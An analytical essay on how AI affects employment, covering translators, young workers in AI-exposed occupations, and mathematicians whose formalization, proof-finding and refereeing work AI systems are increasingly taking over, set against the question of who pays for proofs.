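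In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford compared 695 American labour markets in which people took up Google Translate at different rates. Where use rose by one percentage point more, employment of translators grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that without Google Translate there would have been about 28,000 more translators over 2010 to 2023. Added to the official count, these might have brought the occupation above 100,000. An occupation can therefore grow for over a decade while automation keeps it smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a graph of total employment would not show that effect.

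The total also combines two kinds of work. Interpreters work aloud in hospitals and courts, where a mistake can be serious and somebody has to be present. Translators work on text, which machines handle better, so the number of people who make a living from written translation has probably done worse than the total.

Language models affected freelancers soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong, in *AI and Jobs* (2023), studied a large online freelance marketplace before and after the release. Compared with freelancers in less affected fields, translators got about 9% fewer jobs and earned about 30% less, so their earnings per job must have fallen by nearly a quarter. Web developers got about 6% more jobs and earned much more. The researchers suggest that AI helps workers in each occupation up to a tipping point, after which it is good enough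 to begin replacing them. They thought translators had already passed that point.

Language models make individual translators faster. Ali Merali of Yale gave 300 professional translators tasks with models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, they finished about 12% sooner, and their work got better marks. They also earned more per minute, because the experiment paid by the task. Outside the experiment, though, agencies can lower their rates. Many now ask translators to correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing, and pay less per word than for a fresh translation. A translator whose rate falls by a third has to work 50% faster to earn the same.

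In early 2024, 36% of translators surveyed by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. But the results fit what happened on the freelance marketplace. As with Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, automation took over the expert part of the job, writing well in another language, and left the correcting to people.

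### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The occupations above are few and took decades to change, so economists who want an early warning look across hundreds of occupations at once. According to Brookings' review *Research on AI and the labor market*, they usually score each occupation's exposure to AI and compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. The score estimates how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up, not whether employers have used AI for them.

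*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

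Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall, and base pay hardly changed. The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, since those already in them weren't leaving or losing their jobs more often.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations. Anthropic classifies each conversation by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and held steady or rose where they mostly worked with the model. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is responsible for the decline, because higher interest rates or the end of remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

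The three economists also give reasons for doubt. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already following different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms, than in national surveys. The most important concern is education. The gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18%. It fell to about 9% after the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and with further adjustments it was no longer distinguishable from chance. A poor job market for all new graduates could explain this. AI could also be replacing the knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these explanations.

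*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, combined administrative records of job starts and departures between January 2019 and March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers had a language model score the tasks in France's official directory of occupations for exposure to AI. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators, interpreters and journalists.

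Young people in those occupations also left permanent jobs 23% less often, compared with 6% less often in the least exposed occupations. Suppose an occupation used to hire 1,000 young people a year and lose 1,000. After these changes it would hire 720 and lose 770, so it would shrink by only 50 a year, although 280 fewer young people would get in. An occupation can therefore look stable while it becomes much harder to enter. This helps to explain the finding in the official summary, Banque de France's *Generative AI*, that total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

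A November 2026 study by Canada's national statistics office, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. According to Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the office found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier study for the same office, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), similarly found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of a job's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, but Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether the recent trends were due to AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid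 demographic change or trade tensions with the United States.

These results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Hiring of young people also fell in the least exposed French occupations, as it did in Canada, so what matters is whether it fell further in the exposed ones. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found a similar pattern in how easily unemployed Canadians find jobs. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, according to The Logic, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs hardly differed. The researchers don't claim that AI alone caused this.

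Age bands explain some of the disagreement. In the American payroll data, the gap for workers aged 26 to 30 was only about 5%, too small to distinguish from chance in the main sample. Grouping everyone from 15 to 29, as Mehdi and Frenette did, would dilute an effect concentrated on people in their first years after college. Some of the disagreement also depends on whether researchers measure hiring or employment. Fewer hires take years to show up in total employment, particularly if people are staying in their jobs longer, so a decline will appear in hiring data first.

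Findings from Norway and Sweden are harder to reconcile. In 2025, 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI at work, the highest rate in Europe, compared with an EU average of 15%. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there used three different methods and found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises. The Swedish researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. If AI were the main reason young people everywhere were struggling to find work, Norway should be among the first places to show it.

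Economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in June 2026 that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. That still seems right, but there is better evidence on how any effect occurs than on its size. In the United States, France and Canada, the difference between workers exposed to AI and other workers appears in hiring, with no matching rise in departures. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen in much the same way. When jobs decline like this, the people harmed are mostly those who were never hired, and layoff figures don't include them.

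The table sets the cases side by side. The figures come from different sources and periods, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Case | What machines took over | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human computers, 1945 to about 1970 | All of the calculation | Disappeared; some became programmers or engineers | No reliable series |
| Research mathematicians, since about 1970 | Long calculations, many integrals | No sign of a loss; US doctorates rose from about 700 a year in the mid-1980s to about 2,000 | No known effect |
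| US bank tellers, 1980 to 2010 | Handling cash | About 500,000 to 550,000 | Stayed low |
| US bank tellers, late 2000s to 2023 | Most routine reasons to visit a branch | About 600,000 to 350,000 | About $39,000 in 2024, a fifth below the US median |
| US radiologists, 2016 to 2025 | Parts of image reading and report writing | Shortage; record number of training places | About $520,000, up roughly a tenth in real terms since 2015 |
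| US translators and interpreters, 2010 to 2023 | First drafts of written translation | About 58,000 to 78,000, perhaps 28,000 fewer than without machine translation | Freelance earnings on one site fell about 30% after ChatGPT |
| US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, 2022 to 2026 | Varies by job | 19% below less exposed peers | Base pay little changed |

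## Which parts of a mathematician's work have machines taken over?

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, so software that reads images left them plenty to do. Translators had less other work. Like radiologists, research mathematicians do many different things, and machines have got much further with some than with others.

| Task | What it involves | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
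| Choosing questions | Deciding which problems deserve months or years | Expert |
| Theory-building | Inventing the definitions, concepts and questions that organize a field | Expert |
| Conjecturing | Guessing from examples what holds in general | Expert guess, routine examples |
| Finding a proof | Getting from known results to the new statement | Expert, with routine stretches |
| Checking a proof | Following every step and looking for gaps | Mostly routine, but slow |
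| Formalizing | Rewriting a proof so that a proof assistant can check it | Mostly routine |
| Writing up | Turning the argument into something colleagues can follow | Mixed |
| Refereeing | Advising a journal whether a paper is correct and worth publishing | Mixed |
| Teaching | Lecturing, setting and marking problems, supervising students | Mixed |

The labels are rough and relative. "Routine" here means work that most specialists in the area could do with enough patience, since almost nobody outside mathematics could check a research proof.

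Mathematics never had a large class of clerks to do its routine work. A professor checks a long proof personally or asks a colleague to do it. A program that takes over routine work therefore eliminates few jobs, because the people who did that work have other things to do, but one that takes over expert work affects the whole profession.

### Formalization

Formalizing a proof is the part of mathematics most like posting entries in a ledger. The argument already exists, and somebody has to copy it into a strict format where mistakes show up at once.

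Writing mathematics in a form that a machine can check used to be very slow. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk wrote that a person defines the concepts and supplies the proofs, and the machine checks them. They estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes that estimate alongside a recent case, in which OpenAI took 17 hours to formalize its 166-page paper on the equations that describe how fluids move. The table applies the 2005 rate, at 50 working weeks a year, to that paper and three other projects.

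| Text | Pages | One person at the 2005 rate | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics | About 500 | 10 years | 1 week |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 2.6 years | 11 days |
| OpenAI's paper on fluid equations | 166 | 3.3 years | 17 hours |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 | 300 years | 24 days |

The estimates for a person are too low, especially for the research papers, which are denser and rely on earlier literature that somebody would also have to formalize. The blog post's guess is that a research page takes twenty times as much work, which would put OpenAI's paper at about 66 years. But the last column understates the machine's effort, because it gives elapsed time with many agents working at once.

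Money is a better measure, and the textbook project published its costs. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 agents running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Some wrote the definitions and statements in Lean, some filled in proofs, and others reviewed the code or kept a list of unsolved difficulties. They finished all 340 of the book's main theorems and definitions for roughly $100,000, or $200 a page. If a person needs a 40-hour week for each page, that is equivalent to paying them $5 an hour. The researchers claim only that the cost matches or undercuts the salaries of a team of human experts, which suggests that people had also become much faster since 2005. About half of the text the agents read was in runs that broke off for technical reasons, and the researchers think the same model could do the work for between a third and a tenth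 of the price.

The agents had the most trouble with definitions. They defined one basic object three times in different chapters, and they wrote two different definitions of a more complicated construction, both wrong. Other agents went on proving whatever the faulty definitions allowed. When a statement turned out to be false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to its source.

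Anthropic reports that five months later, in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and a group led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working on a formal version since 2024 and expected to need years. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, generating about ten times as much text as the textbook had needed. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful attempt used a map of which statements depended on which, so that each agent could see what to prove next. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave occasional instructions about priorities. The agents had a published version of Wiles's argument to follow,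 and Anthropic concedes that their code is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of every finite group, and the human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced in October that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a formal proof in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

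Ordinary mathematicians can now do this on a smaller scale. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize a theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. *Weekly reads* (Alonso, 2026) lists a formal version of the Stacks Project, a huge online reference work on algebraic geometry, among one week's news in November.

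Formalization had some human workers to displace, many of them volunteers early in their careers. In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began formalizing a proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) reports that volunteers were making good progress when a company called Math Inc. stopped communicating and had its AI agent finish the proof alone. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so the formal proof by itself was worth little to the volunteers, who had wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library that others could use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but fear that rushing it will cause lasting damage. Agents produce correct code quickly, but organizing it so that people can build on it still takes human judgment,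 much as setting up a company's accounts takes more skill than filling them in.

### Finding proofs

Finding proofs takes far more expertise than formalizing them. Over about nine months in 2026, machines went from proving minor results to settling famous problems.

In February, eleven mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, using ten lemmas (smaller results needed to prove a larger theorem) from their own unpublished research. Each had a proof of about five pages. Anyone, including AI developers, had a week to prove them. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that OpenAI's model seems to have proved five and Google DeepMind's six. The two models solved partly different problems, so AI systems solved as many as eight in total. The best public models had solved two, and outsiders who linked several models together added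 only one more.

At least a couple of the lemmas had been open for years before the organizers solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Experts called one of OpenAI's proofs completely correct and beautiful. But the models also produced thousands of pages of what Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called "garbage", with errors deep in tedious calculations. The organizers struggled to tell which answers were right.

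The next results disproved statements that most experts believed. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitable grid give a number that grows only slightly faster than n, and mathematicians expected that no arrangement would do essentially better. In May, a model at OpenAI (2026) found arrangements that do.

In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude had found. A polynomial in one variable that has the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, so it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that something similar holds for polynomials in several variables, with a quantity called the Jacobian determinant in place of the slope. Claude's counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends three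 different points to the same place. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, quotes Akhil Mathew, the Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Mathew said that anyone could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. Two months later, OpenAI's 166-page paper on fluid equations appeared with a formal proof attached.

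Finding a proof also turned out to cost little. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to ten open problems. At the prices the company charged for one of its public models, the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 a problem, the same as formalizing one textbook page in March. The $2,000 presumably leaves out what OpenAI spent on problems the model failed to solve.

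OpenAI's failed attempts became visible in October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the model solved or made some progress on 372 of them, about one in eleven. A person could hardly work this way, because about 3,600 failed attempts would fill many careers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because it found a sign error in one and the other two depended on that one.

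About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the withdrawn ones did. But the code doesn't always cover what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, found that the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code did not include the theorem's main statement. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before all the formal proofs were ready.

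By November the results included the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal proof runs to 17 million lines that no one has read. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how people rushed to check the proof with a proof checker he had just written. Pagel also lists a proof that the fastest possible methods of multiplying large matrices have an exponent of exactly 9/4, a value mathematicians had sought since 1969. By her count, about three of the famous open problems on Wikipedia's list were solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen were solved in 2026, all with AI.

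### Writing, refereeing and teaching

Writing up results falls between the clerk's work and the expert's. People and the model prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results together. By October the model was producing hundreds of papers, but according to Pagel, people find most of OpenAI's results this year unintelligible.

Good exposition can matter as much as a proof. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* retells a story from the mathematician William Thurston, who proved a string of dramatic theorems about geometric structures called foliations early in his career. He was much worse at explaining the ideas than at proving theorems, so other mathematicians left the subject and it died. Hundreds of unreadable papers might have the same effect.

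Checking correctness has always been only part of a referee's job. Gloeckle and colleagues cite Buzzard's account that referees convince themselves the methods are strong enough to give the result, without checking every line. Wiles's first attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem shows the risk. He announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months later, and the repair took about a year. A formal proof would relieve referees of checking correctness and leave them to decide whether the result is worth publishing.

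AI has affected teaching mostly through students' use of it. Avigad points out that students can already use AI to do the homework that mathematicians have set for decades. He worries most about the courses that mathematics departments teach to engineers, computer scientists and business students, since these courses pay for many of the departments' posts. Engineering departments might stop asking for the courses, which would put those posts at risk even if lecturing isn't automated.

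### Asking questions and building theories

In July, Buzzard called machines "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions. Their questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false, he told Roytburg, and the great problems are named after the people who posed them. People also chose the problems behind the year's big results. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, and Erdős and Riemann had posed others long ago.

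Machines do better at finding patterns that people then turn into questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how five mathematicians wanted the largest possible value of a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. They gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes short programs and keeps improving the best ones. The programs became strikingly simple when the number of cards was a power of two. The mathematicians had to notice this pattern and explain it themselves. In doing so, they found high-dimensional cubes, which they had not been looking for, in a structure that people had studied for fifty years.

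Theory-building is harder to recognize than a proof. Bessis, the former mathematician who wrote about the "theorem economy", says that his second-best theorem is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The proof takes a few pages of ordinary algebra. In cases like this, much of the achievement is finding the definitions that make the theorem easy.

In August, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi had seen no AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework, though they expected that to change sooner rather than later. Their *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides AI's results into counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, and known techniques applied where experts hadn't thought to use them. The unit distance result belongs in the second group because it used number theory that specialists in the problem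 had no reason to know.

Some of the autumn's results fit their division. OpenAI's work on the fluid equations gives a counterexample, though a very long one, by showing that a smooth flow can break down. In October the company disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that a certain kind of logic puzzle has no great shortcut, so the disproof amounts to showing that one exists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the matrix result each show that something holds without exception, so neither is a counterexample. Both could still be clever combinations of known techniques. Nobody can say for the Riemann hypothesis until people have understood the proof, though Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains new connections or methods.

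The clearest sign of theory-building comes from physics. In November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted a candidate theory of quantum gravity, a new framework he had worked on for months with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In mathematics, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows progress in writing existing definitions correctly, a skill related to inventing good ones but much easier. The textbook agents kept getting definitions wrong in March, but in August Buzzard judged Claude's code robust enough for others to build on.

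There is little evidence that an AI has built a mathematical theory alone, and it would be hard to tell if one had. People learn a theory's value by using it, which takes years, and the Riemann proof was two weeks old in early December. Schneier and Rafi's description of what AI had done was fair in August, but it is now much more doubtful as an account of the limits of what AI can do.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this summer and then joined OpenAI, distrusts such limits on principle. He told Understanding AI that people had said AI would never do mathematics at all, then that it would never get beyond competition problems. Greg Burnham, who studies AI capabilities at the research group Epoch AI, was more cautious. In August he thought the evidence was consistent with either a ceiling on new ideas or continued progress, but developments in the autumn have made a ceiling look less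 likely.

### Do AI provers complement mathematicians?

Many mathematicians at this summer's international congress expected AI to help them rather than replace them. Yu Deng, a new Fields medallist, predicted that people would develop theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details. As AI improved, he said, mathematicians would redefine what counted as a detail. Jordan Ellenberg made the same argument in a 2014 book, comparing mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball.

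Computer algebra made mathematicians faster without replacing their expertise, and for a while the same was true of AI. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a question about a 1983 optimization method. The model repeatedly gave him wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and he fed the sound parts back to it. He had a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Ryu needed his own expertise throughout, but the model sped up his work. He has since joined OpenAI.

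A more specific version of the argument divides the work by breadth and depth, so that AI tries many problems while a person stays with one for years. AlphaEvolve is a good example of breadth. Four mathematicians gave it 67 problems over a few months, and it improved on the best known answer to 23 and matched it on another 36. An expert might have needed months for any one of these, but nobody is expert in all 67. Terence Tao, one of the four, said current models are good at finding "low-hanging fruit" on long lists of problems. OpenAI used the same method on 4,000 problems. The claim that depth is left to people is harder to defend, because AI also solved the Riemann hypothesis and the fluid equations in the same year, and these were about as deep as problems get, although Alpöge steered repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis.

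Tao expects a division of labour in which AI and formal verification could fill gaps in a team's skills and let mathematicians specialize for the first time, The Decoder reports. He adds that the amount of automation one can use before it turns into "slop" depends on how strictly the work is checked. Lean has made checking strict enough for formal proofs sooner than most people expected.

But much of the new specialization has been among machines. In the textbook project, different agents stated, proved and reviewed the results, and the seven researchers intervened only a handful of times. Peng's remarks about priorities during the Fermat project sound more like a manager's than those of a colleague supplying a missing skill. A team organized this way has room for only a few people.

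Litt's position shifted during the year. He told Howlett in March that he expected to do the best work of his life within five years, "because I'll have these amazing tools". By September, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) started from the premise that AI will soon surpass people at most or all of mathematics. He still thought AI "arguably" weaker at theory-building, asking questions and exposition, but he advised mathematicians against retreating to those skills, because universities adapt more slowly than models improve. He now bases the case for mathematicians on human understanding, which a machine's answers don't provide. Unlike the argument from complementarity, this one would hold even if AI did every task better.

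### If proving was the expert task

Spreadsheets automated the easy part of accountants' work. If AI provers automate the expert part of mathematicians' work, Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that people with less training will be able to do the rest, for lower pay.

Mathematics appears to be getting easier to enter. Anyone with an AI subscription can now formalize a paper or try an open problem, and some investors have welcomed the return of the gentleman scientist. But few of the year's famous results came from amateurs. Alpöge has a Harvard degree and spent a decade working with algorithms on this kind of problem, and OpenAI solved its problems with models that outsiders could not use.

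Mathematicians' best reply is that people must learn to prove things before they can do the remaining tasks. Telling a promising definition from a useless one, or seeing which of 722 papers matters, takes judgment that comes from years of trying to prove theorems. If so, in Autor and Thompson's terms, the hardest task left would be at least as hard as proving, and entering the profession would get no easier. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and giving credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it decisively, introducing new concepts and taking responsibility for the result.

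The reply is convincing about training but much less so about how many mathematicians will be needed. If the remaining work is harder, the same theory predicts that fewer people will do it, as happened with accounting clerks, whose pay rose while their jobs disappeared. Most papers prove something inside a mathematical theory that somebody else built, and few mathematicians create one that others adopt. Even if theory-building stays human, it could keep today's mathematicians employed only if demand for it grew a great deal.

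## If proofs become cheap, who will want more of them?

AI systems can now prove some new research results cheaply. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that at least one of four AI systems produced a passing proof for seven of the ten problems in the second round of First Proof, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars of computing per problem.

When budgets became cheap, Allen Sneider's clients ordered more of them, because each extra version could help them decide whether to hire or borrow. Mathematicians will gain similarly only if demand for theorems grows enough to give a price elasticity above 1. It is hard to say who would want that many more theorems, because hardly anybody buys them now.

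### Who pays mathematicians

Universities employ the most mathematicians, and they pay largely for teaching. In 2023, about 19,900 people with doctorates in mathematics or statistics worked at four-year US colleges and universities, according to *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions*, a table from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. About a third of them, 6,450, mainly did research and development. Another 1,700 were mainly managers or administrators, so most of the remaining 11,750 were probably teaching.

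Private companies employed another 13,050, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers*, and presumably few of them proved theorems for a living. New graduates lean further towards industry. NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* shows that, among men who finished such doctorates in 2024 and had a job lined up, 38% were going to academic posts. But nearly as many men had arranged postdoctoral positions as jobs, and most postdoctoral positions are at universities.

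Governments and foundations pay for research more directly, but they pay much less. The mathematics division of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of pure mathematics, gave out roughly $250 million a year in the early 2020s. A typical grant covers up to two months of a professor's summer salary and helps support a student or a postdoc, while the university pays for the academic year. The nearest thing to a published price for a theorem is the million dollars the Clay Mathematics Institute offered for each of seven problems, but the prize never worked like a price. Grigori Perelman, the only person to solve one of the problems before 2026, turned the money down.

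Universities pay mathematicians to teach, and the price of a proof doesn't change how many teachers they need. A department that fills 4,000 places a year in classes of 40 runs 100 classes. If each professor teaches four of them, it needs 25 professors, whether proofs are expensive or free. Universities choose professors by their research, so theorems have mostly decided who got a post, but the number of posts has depended on how many students signed up for calculus.

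The recent rise and fall in enrollment in American mathematics courses had nothing to do with proofs. Enrollment grew sharply from 2005 to 2015, then dropped by a fifth or more at every level by 2021, according to *The 2025 CBMS Survey*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The MAA puts the total fall at 30%, which took enrollment back to where it had been from 1990 to 2005. Much of the fall came from universities leaving courses below college level to two-year colleges. Bressoud found in *Explosive Growth of Advanced Undergraduate Statistics* that the earlier growth in calculus was almost entirely at research universities, along with their engineering programmes.

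The collapse of the Soviet Union is a rough test of what universities do when theorems suddenly become plentiful. NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) summarizes a study of it by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% settled in the United States, bringing theorems and methods that had developed in relative isolation from the West. The number of research jobs stayed roughly fixed. Americans whose work overlapped most with the newcomers' became more likely to move, sometimes to weaker institutions, and many stopped publishing early. The total output of mathematicians in the United States didn't grow substantially.

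An AI prover doesn't need a salary, so it won't take anybody's post as an émigré could, but it does compete for journal pages and credit. The study's more useful lesson is that the people who paid for American mathematics had more or less settled how much of it they wanted, and a large supply of excellent new work didn't change their minds.

### Buyers with budgets

The best case for rising demand starts with the customers who already pay for proofs. After the flaw that Thomas Nicely found in the Pentium cost Intel $475 million, chipmakers began proving that their arithmetic circuits were correct, and hired logicians to do it. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The program is about 8,700 lines long and took around two person-years to design and write, while the proof took about 20. At ten times the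 cost of the software, only customers with aircraft or weapons to protect would order a proof. If AI cut the cost of a proof to a tenth of the software's, almost any software company might become a customer.

Something similar has already happened with a simpler kind of proof. When a customer of Amazon's cloud business sets rules about who may open its files, a program translates the rules into logic and proves whether, say, a stranger could open them. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022) that the company's provers were answering about a billion of these questions every day. Demand for proofs grew enormously once they cost almost nothing, as the optimists' argument requires. But no mathematician works on any of these proofs. This is the case in the elasticity formula where the machine does 100% of the work and human hours per proof are zero. Specialists built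 and still maintain the system, but they don't need to hire anyone when the number of proofs doubles.

Formally verified software will probably create jobs for people who can state exactly what a program is supposed to do. Most of these jobs are likely to go to engineers who know the program, rather than to people trained in topology.

Cryptography is a better example of a field that needs mathematicians. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a proposed encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem about curves by Ernst Kani that was unrelated to cryptography. Anyone relying on SIKE would have benefited from employing someone who knew that theorem. Unfortunately for mathematicians, AI is especially good at finding this kind of connection. Bessis calls the unused value of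 existing mathematics the "Overhang". A language model can train on all of the millions of mathematics articles, while Bessis points out that a mathematician reads a few hundred in a career.

Science and engineering would also use more mathematics if it were cheaper. Proofs and Prompts includes Juhász's list of mathematical fields that researchers have applied to detecting and treating cancer, including differential equations and topological data analysis. But these customers want the answer. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations of plasma containment if this brought fusion power closer, even if people took another century or two to understand the result. He wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis.

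AI companies themselves are the biggest new spenders on theorems. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, says that large technology companies and startups have spent billions of dollars on getting language models to prove theorems. Bessis tried to work out why. A friend had asked him for advice on starting a company in AI for pure mathematics, and the only useful products he could think of were literature search tools and interactive proof assistants, both hard to sell to "such a tiny market". Yet investors were reportedly putting hundreds of millions into such startups. He concluded that they were investing in the story that AI would "solve" mathematics as it had beaten people at Go and chess.

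If companies want proofs as demonstrations, their demand is limited, because a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis can be solved for the first time only once. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that company money may also steer research towards questions that suit machines. AI companies do hire mathematicians, as *Hostages* (2026) notes, but the work is unlike that of a traditional research post. Bessis adds that these companies can hire only a limited number of mathematicians.

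Optimists are also right that mathematicians can't run out of questions, because each answer raises new ones. But demand in the economist's sense means that somebody gives up money or time for the answer. The website that collects Paul Erdős's problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which Tao thinks are probably correct. They are free and answer questions that a famous mathematician asked, yet in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them.

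### Readers and client departments

Experts' time is limited. Even before AI, according to *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), people were producing mathematics faster than anybody could usefully absorb it. Pagel reports that Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in four pages, alongside the 17-million-line formal version. Reading the formal version at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", with proofs piling up faster than people can write them up, referee them or work them into textbooks. Bessen's cloth buyers had enough cloth once they had curtains, and mathematicians may already be close to having enough theorems.

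The limit may not be so rigid. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues that people cope with complexity by inventing better abstractions. Undergraduates now learn in a few years what took the best minds centuries to work out. AI could compress its own findings in the same way, so readers could take in far more of them. But then AI would also be making the mathematics easier to understand, and mathematicians would have less to do even if people wanted more mathematics.

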